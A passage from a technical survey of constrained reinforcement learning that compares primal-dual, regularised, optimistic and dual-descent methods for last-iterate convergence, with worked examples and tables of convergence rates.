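Each candidate has passed the cost check, so violations cannot cancel as they do in NPG-PD. In the two-action example with T = 10,000, a reward step raises θ by about 0.006 and a cost step lowers it by about 0.007. The policy moves to p = 0.3 plus the tolerance within a few hundred iterations and stays within about 0.002 of it. The algorithm takes 0.8 cost steps per reward step, and this ratio plays the role of λ*.

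The tolerance also lets the policy settle slightly above the limit d. A designer can compensate by subtracting the tolerance from d in advance, which lowers the reward by the amount calculated above. Noise can push the true cost higher still. Reward steps and cost steps balance when cost steps make up a fraction λ*/(1 + λ*) of the total. If λ* = 20, the estimated cost has to exceed the threshold in 95% of batches, which puts the true cost about 1.7 standard errors above it. Rescaling the rewards changes λ*, which also changes this bias unless the optimiser makes all its steps the same length.

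Unlike NPG-PD's bound, CRPO's grows with the numbers of states and actions. The theorem also requires a very accurate critic, trained for roughly T steps in each of the T iterations. For a two-layer network of width m, an error of order m^(−1/8) remains, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide.

Xu and colleagues claimed a faster rate than primal-dual methods with function approximation. Their bound on constraint violation shrinks as 1/√T, whereas the 2020 bound for NPG-PD shrank as T^(−1/4). The extended analysis of NPG-PD has since also reached 1/√T, up to approximation error.

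In experiments on balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two limits, CRPO kept costs close to the limits and met them sooner than a multiplier method with a tuned step size. The multiplier method tended to overshoot or undershoot the limits and earned less reward. Both tasks are small, and the comparison did not include a multiplier with a proportional term.

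## Convergence of the final policy

NPG-PD's averages converge, but its policy keeps cycling. In the two-action example, no gradient moves the policy toward p = 0.3 when the multiplier is at its optimal value. Researchers have made the final policy converge in three main ways: adding curvature to the Lagrangian, using the previous gradient to predict the next one, and nearly solving the policy problem before each multiplier step.

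### How curvature stops the circling

Entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness from earlier sections, pays the agent −τ log π(a|s) at every step. With this bonus, the Lagrangian of the two-action example is

0.2 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.3) − τ [ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ].

For each price it has a single maximum, at

p = σ((0.8 − λ)/τ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The best response no longer jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.8. It slides down as λ rises, and at τ = 0.1 the price λ = 0.885 selects p = 0.3. A smaller τ makes the slide steeper, so the price has to be more accurate:

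| Entropy weight τ | Price that selects p = 0.3 | p if the price is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.647 | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.321 |
| 0.01 | 0.808 | 0.538 |

The bonus also acts as friction on the circling. Let x and y be the distances of p and λ from the new optimum. The entropy has curvature 1/(0.3 × 0.7) = 4.76 at p = 0.3, so the rates become

dx/dt = −y − 4.76τx and dy/dt = x.

The squared distance x² + y² now falls at the rate 9.5τx². With τ = 0.1, each loop around the optimum is 79% smaller than the one before.

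Curvature in the multiplier works too. If we add ωλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, which the multiplier's side minimises, the multiplier step becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ηω)λ + ηg).

The factor 1 − ηω gradually reduces the effect of old violations on λ. With ω = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, each oscillation is 27% smaller than the last.

### What the regularisation costs

Both terms move the optimum. The regularised multiplier stops changing when ωλ = g, so it can stay positive only if the violation persists. With ω = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, the agent in the example settles at p = 0.38. Substituting the best multiplier, max(0, g)/ω, turns the objective into J_r − max(0, g)²/(2ω), which is the quadratic penalty with β = 1/(2ω). Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the violation at this optimum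 is at most ωλ*, and in the example it equals this bound, 0.08.

The entropy bonus does no harm in the two-action example, because the cost limit already fixes p. If the agent can also idle, for no reward and no cost, then at τ = 0.1 it idles in about 8% of episodes and earns 0.017 less reward. In general, the policy that maximises the regularised objective within the cost limit earns at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) less than the best policy within that limit, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is below 1 only if τ is about 0.007 or less.

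A small error therefore requires weak regularisation, which provides little damping and allows only small steps. In the example, simultaneous steps of size η widen the circle slightly, and the entropy bonus outweighs this only if η is below 4.76τ. With the best step size, the distance from the optimum halves about every 24 steps at τ = 0.1 and every 2,400 steps at τ = 0.01.

### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

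In 2023, Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, used both terms with a common weight τ. Their regularized policy gradient primal-dual method, RPG-PD, updates the policy and the multiplier together:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s)^(1−ητ) × exp(η Q_t(s, a)),
λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + ηg_t, kept between 0 and a cap.

Here Q_t(s, a) is the expected return for the reward r − λ_t c after taking action a in state s, including later entropy bonuses. The algorithm also keeps every action's probability above a small positive constant, because log π(a|s) has no lower bound.

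The proof measures the squared distance of the pair (π_t, λ_t) from the regularised optimum, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the policy. This distance shrinks by a factor e^(−ητ) per iteration until it reaches a floor of order η/τ. To reach a final error of ε, Ding and colleagues set τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. The product ητ is then of order ε⁶, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ iterations, ignoring logarithms, and halving the error multiplies that number by 64.

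This guarantee applies to every policy after that point, so if training uses a slightly stricter limit, the final policy, and not just the average, meets the original limit.

RPG-PD's basic theorem assumes exact values of Q_t and g_t. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) allow sampled estimates and general differentiable policies with finitely many actions. Their method uses the same two regularisers as RPG-PD and finds its natural gradient direction by regression. It needs about 1/ε⁴ samples if the regression can fit the advantages perfectly. Otherwise an error of order ε_bias^(1/6) remains, where ε_bias is the mean squared prediction error, so even an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of order 0.1.

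Two conditions limit where the result applies. First, the algorithm has to restart the environment from a sampled state once for each action, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. It needs these restarts to average over all the actions, which keeps the unbounded log π(a|s) term from producing unbounded noise. Second, the Fisher matrix must be non-degenerate, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive constant for every θ. The two-action softmax policy violates this condition because its Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

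For episodes of fixed length, Müller and colleagues (2024) also regularised both the policy and the multiplier. Lu and colleagues give the rate of that method as 1/ε¹⁰, with further factors that grow with the number of actions and the length of the episode.

### C-PG and deterministic policies

Montenegro and colleagues' algorithm, C-PG, regularises only the multiplier. It takes an ordinary gradient step on J_r − λJ_c, measures g for the new policy and updates λ with the ω rule above. The final policy's expected reward is within ε + ωλ*²/2 of the optimum, and its expected violation is at most 4ε + ωλ*, where ε is the remaining optimisation error. The violation bound applies to the average of max(0, g) over training runs, so slack in some runs cannot cancel violations in others. Mondal and Aggarwal's theorem, as stated, bounds the average of g itself.

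C-PG's theory needs the Lagrangian to have a saddle point, a policy and a price that are each optimal given the other. It also needs gradient domination, which in its basic form requires

‖∇L(θ, λ)‖ ≥ α (max over θ′ of L(θ′, λ) − L(θ, λ))

for some fixed α > 0 and every θ and λ. A policy far from the best response then always has a substantial gradient, so it cannot get stuck. In the two-action example, the ratio of gradient to shortfall is p when λ is below 0.8 and 1 − p when λ is above. It has no positive lower bound unless training keeps p away from 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues make the same objection more generally, that C-PG's rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

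If the condition holds, C-PG needs about 1/ε² steps with exact gradients or 1/ε⁶ with sampled ones. A stronger condition on the squared gradient reduces these to 1/ε and 1/ε⁴. With sampled gradients, the theorem requires a much smaller step size for the policy than for the multiplier, whereas RCPO's theory requires the opposite. The multiplier then stays close to max(0, g)/ω, so the policy in effect performs gradient ascent on an objective with a quadratic penalty.

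C-PG can also produce a deterministic policy for deployment. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a deterministic controller, either to every action or once per episode to the controller's parameters. The designer switches the noise off after training. If J_r and J_c change by at most G per unit of parameter distance, switching off parameter noise of standard deviation s in each of n parameters changes J_r and J_c by at most Gs√n each. Montenegro and colleagues prove that the deployed controller approaches the best deterministic one under their assumptions. They cite an earlier method that learns the deterministic policy directly and needs about 1/ε¹⁸ samples.

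The saddle-point assumption is restrictive here. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, the two-action example has a duality gap and therefore no saddle point. The assumption can be easier to satisfy in problems with continuous actions, because a controller can choose an intermediate speed instead of randomising between two actions.

### Optimistic updates

The second route leaves the optimum where it is. An optimistic method replaces the current gradient by a forecast, twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the two-action example with simultaneous steps of size η, the distances from the optimum follow

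x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2y_t − y_{t−1}),
y_{t+1} = y_t + η(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

With η = 0.1, the circle shrinks by 27% per revolution, whereas ordinary gradient steps widen it. At the optimum, the current and previous gradients are equal, so the forecast adds no bias.

The policy step uses the multiplier λ_t + (λ_t − λ_{t−1}). The difference in brackets is roughly η times the latest violation, so it is close to the proportional term of the PID Lagrangian method.

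Ding and colleagues' optimistic method, OPG-PD, applies the forecast to tables of action probabilities. The distance from its iterates to the set of optimal solutions shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so the number of iterations needed to reach accuracy ε grows only with log(1/ε). The theorem assumes that gradients are exact, that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies, and that an episode can start in any state with positive probability. A robot that always starts at its charging station violates the last assumption.

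The constant factor can be extremely close to 1. Take ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, a uniform start and a safety margin of 1, and set the published formula's one unspecified constant to 1. The bound then needs more than 10¹⁹ iterations to shrink by a factor of e, and the largest step size the theorem allows is about 0.00006. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2 gave steady convergence without oscillation, so the formula is of little use for predicting practical speed.

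ReLOAD, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another optimistic method. It has a last-iterate guarantee but no stated rate.

### Dual descent

The third route uses the fact that the entropy bonus removes the kink in the dual function. In the two-action example, the regularised dual function is

D_τ(λ) = 0.2 + 0.3λ + τ log(1 + e^((0.8−λ)/τ)).

Its slope is 0.3 − p, where p is the unique best response, so ordinary gradient descent can find the minimum. With τ = 0.1, a step size of 0.4, and an exact best response at each step, gradient descent from λ = 0 reaches λ = 0.884 and p = 0.3015 after five multiplier steps.

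In larger problems, each multiplier step requires training the policy almost to optimality in an inner loop. Ying and colleagues (2022) used an accelerated form of gradient descent on the dual function and needed about 1/ε² policy updates in total. Gladin and colleagues (2023) reached a rate of log(1/ε), though Lu and colleagues note that it holds only when ε is very small. Both methods use tabular softmax policies, and their proofs require a starting state distribution that gives every state positive probability.

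An augmented Lagrangian can replace the entropy bonus, because its quadratic term also breaks ties. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that about 1/ε² rounds are enough. Solving the policy problem in round t to the required accuracy, of order 1/t², takes about t² policy steps, so the total number of steps is of order 1/ε⁶. This result also requires a full-support start.

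### One policy step per multiplier step

In October 2026 the same four researchers published a faster method that does not need a full-support start. Lu and colleagues begin with dual descent, regularise both sides and then cut the inner loop down to a single policy step. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Take K regularised natural gradient steps on the reward r − λc, starting from the previous round's policy.
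3. Measure the violation g and update λ with the ω rule, keeping it between zero and a cap.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, fix λ and train a policy for it almost to optimality. Return that policy.

With the step size that Lu and colleagues choose, each policy step sets π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q comes from the previous policy. In a one-step problem such as the two-action example, this is the exact best response. The returned policy comes from an extra training run with the Lagrange multiplier held fixed. Ding and colleagues distinguish between policies produced this way, "from a subroutine", and the last iterate of the main loop. The difference matters little to a designer, because both give one policy to deploy.

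The proof tracks how far the policy lags behind its moving target, the best response to the current λ. The lag combines the errors in the policy's Q-values and in its log-probabilities. For one cost limit and K = 1,

new lag ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) × (old lag + (2/(1 − γ)²) × |change in λ|).

Since (1 + γ)/2 is below 1, a single policy step shrinks the lag. If the multiplier moves slowly enough, the lag stays small without an inner loop.

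The rate follows by working backwards from a target error of ε, with τ and ω both of order ε:

- The error in the returned policy's reward and cost is of order 1/τ times the error in λ, so λ must be accurate to ε².
- A steady error in the measured violation shifts λ by up to 2/ω times as much, so this error must be at most of order ε³.
- A lag causes a measurement error of order lag/τ, so the lag must be at most of order ε⁴.
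- The lag is proportional to the multiplier's step size η, so η is of order ε⁴.

The multiplier takes about 1/(ηω) rounds to settle, which is 1/ε⁵.

A second analysis improves this by starting close to the target. The algorithm first trains a policy for λ = 0 to high accuracy, which takes only about log(1/ε) steps. Let ℓ be the largest error in log π(a|s) compared with the best response. Near the best response, the value that a policy loses is proportional to ℓ², and the next policy depends only on those values. Each policy step therefore roughly squares the error. After K steps,

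new ℓ ≤ (γ/(1 − γ))^(2^K − 1) × (old ℓ + (2/(τ(1 − γ))) × |change in λ|)^(2^K).

The error settles at order (η/τ)^(2^K). It must again be at most of order ε³, but the measurement error is now proportional to ℓ without the factor 1/τ. That allows η to be of order ε^(1 + 3/2^K), so the number of rounds is of order

1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K).

This formula links the single-step method to the nested one:

| Policy steps per multiplier step | Policy updates needed | Increase when ε halves |
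|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 11-fold |
| K = 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 6.7-fold |
| K = 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 5.2-fold |
| about log(1/ε), nested | 1/ε² | 4-fold |

These rates depend on the regularised multiplier. With ω = 0, Lu and colleagues' bounds are 1/ε⁷ for a single step from an arbitrary start and 1/ε⁴ for the nested method.

The constants are restrictive for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the squaring helps only when the sum in brackets is below about 0.01. At τ = 0.01, λ may then move by less than a millionth per round.

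The main theorems also assume exact gradients and costs. An extension covers log-linear policies, in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·θ) for fixed features φ(s, a). It keeps the 1/ε^3.5 rate if the features can fit every Q-value to within order ε⁴. Ding and colleagues' log-linear theorem requires a mean squared error of order ε⁸, which corresponds to an ordinary error of order ε⁴, although Lu and colleagues describe their own requirement as weaker.

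### The rates side by side

The table omits logarithmic factors from the polynomial rates. Effort is measured in policy updates for methods with exact gradients and in samples for methods with sampled gradients, so it is not directly comparable between the two groups.

| Method | Policy class | Gradients | Effort for error ε | Full-support start | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, nested | softmax table | exact | 1/ε² | required | several |
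| Gladin and colleagues, nested | softmax table | exact | log(1/ε) for very small ε | required | several |
| RPG-PD | table | exact | 1/ε⁶ | disputed | one |
| RPG-PD | log-linear | approximate | 1/ε⁶ updates | not required | one |
| OPG-PD | table | exact | log(1/ε) | required | one |
| C-PG | softmax table | exact | 1/ε² | required | several |
| C-PG | general, non-degenerate Fisher matrix | sampled | 1/ε⁶ | required | several |
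| Mondal and Aggarwal | general, non-degenerate Fisher matrix | sampled | 1/ε⁴ | not required | one |
| Augmented Lagrangian | table | exact | 1/ε⁶ | required | several |
| October 2026 method, K = 1 | softmax table | exact | 1/ε^3.5 | not required | several |
| October 2026 method, nested | softmax table | exact | 1/ε² | not required | several |

The entries on full-support starts for C-PG follow Lu and colleagues' comparison, which also lists this assumption for RPG-PD with tables. Ding and colleagues, however, state that RPG-PD does not need it. They treat a single constraint for simplicity and expect their results to extend to several.

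Lu and colleagues call their 1/ε^3.5 rate the best with function approximation, ahead of Mondal and Aggarwal's 1/ε⁴, but only the 1/ε⁴ rate accounts for sampling. The October paper's worst-case argument requires the measured violation to be accurate to ε³. That would take about 1/ε⁶ episodes in every round, although independent errors would partly average out.

### PPO-Lagrangian and the experiments

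None of these theorems covers PPO-Lagrangian with a deep network. Its basic multiplier update has no ω term and no forecast, so the contribution of past violations to λ does not decay. The theorems for sampled gradients also require unbiased estimates, but PPO's are biased because it takes several clipped steps on the same batch and uses advantages from an imperfect critic.

Adding both regularisers to PPO-Lagrangian would not be enough, because the network breaks the assumptions. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. The Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, so it is degenerate. The log-linear theorems require fixed features, so they apply to a deep network only if training changes just the last layer. Gradient domination might hold in the region that training visits, but nobody can check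 this for a large network.

Experiments on small problems mostly confirm the theory. Ding and colleagues compared four methods, all with a step size of 0.1. NPG-PD oscillated and ended with a policy that broke the limit. RPG-PD oscillated early on but then settled, while OPG-PD hardly oscillated and earned slightly more reward. A PID Lagrangian method was also steady but earned much less, possibly because the shared step size did not suit it.

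Lu and colleagues' October paper includes a two-action problem whose optimum also chooses the costly action with probability 0.3. NPG-PD kept oscillating over 1,000 iterations, while their new method settled. With their weights of τ = ω = 0.01, the condition g = ωλ gives a final probability of about 0.31, so the violation should be about 0.01, although they describe it as zero.

The experiments also included two grid problems with 21 and 25 states. The new method converged fastest and without oscillation, even though only four settings were tried for it and 75 for RPG-PD. But every episode started in a uniformly random state, so the tests do not show how the method performs when the starting distribution does not cover every state.

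The augmented-Lagrangian paper also tests its method with function approximation. On one of the grid problems, with 60 features, the augmented Lagrangian method converged reliably, while the log-linear version of RPG-PD and ReLOAD did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian performed about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method, although it has no guarantee. With deep networks on continuous-control tasks, the augmented Lagrangian method did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.
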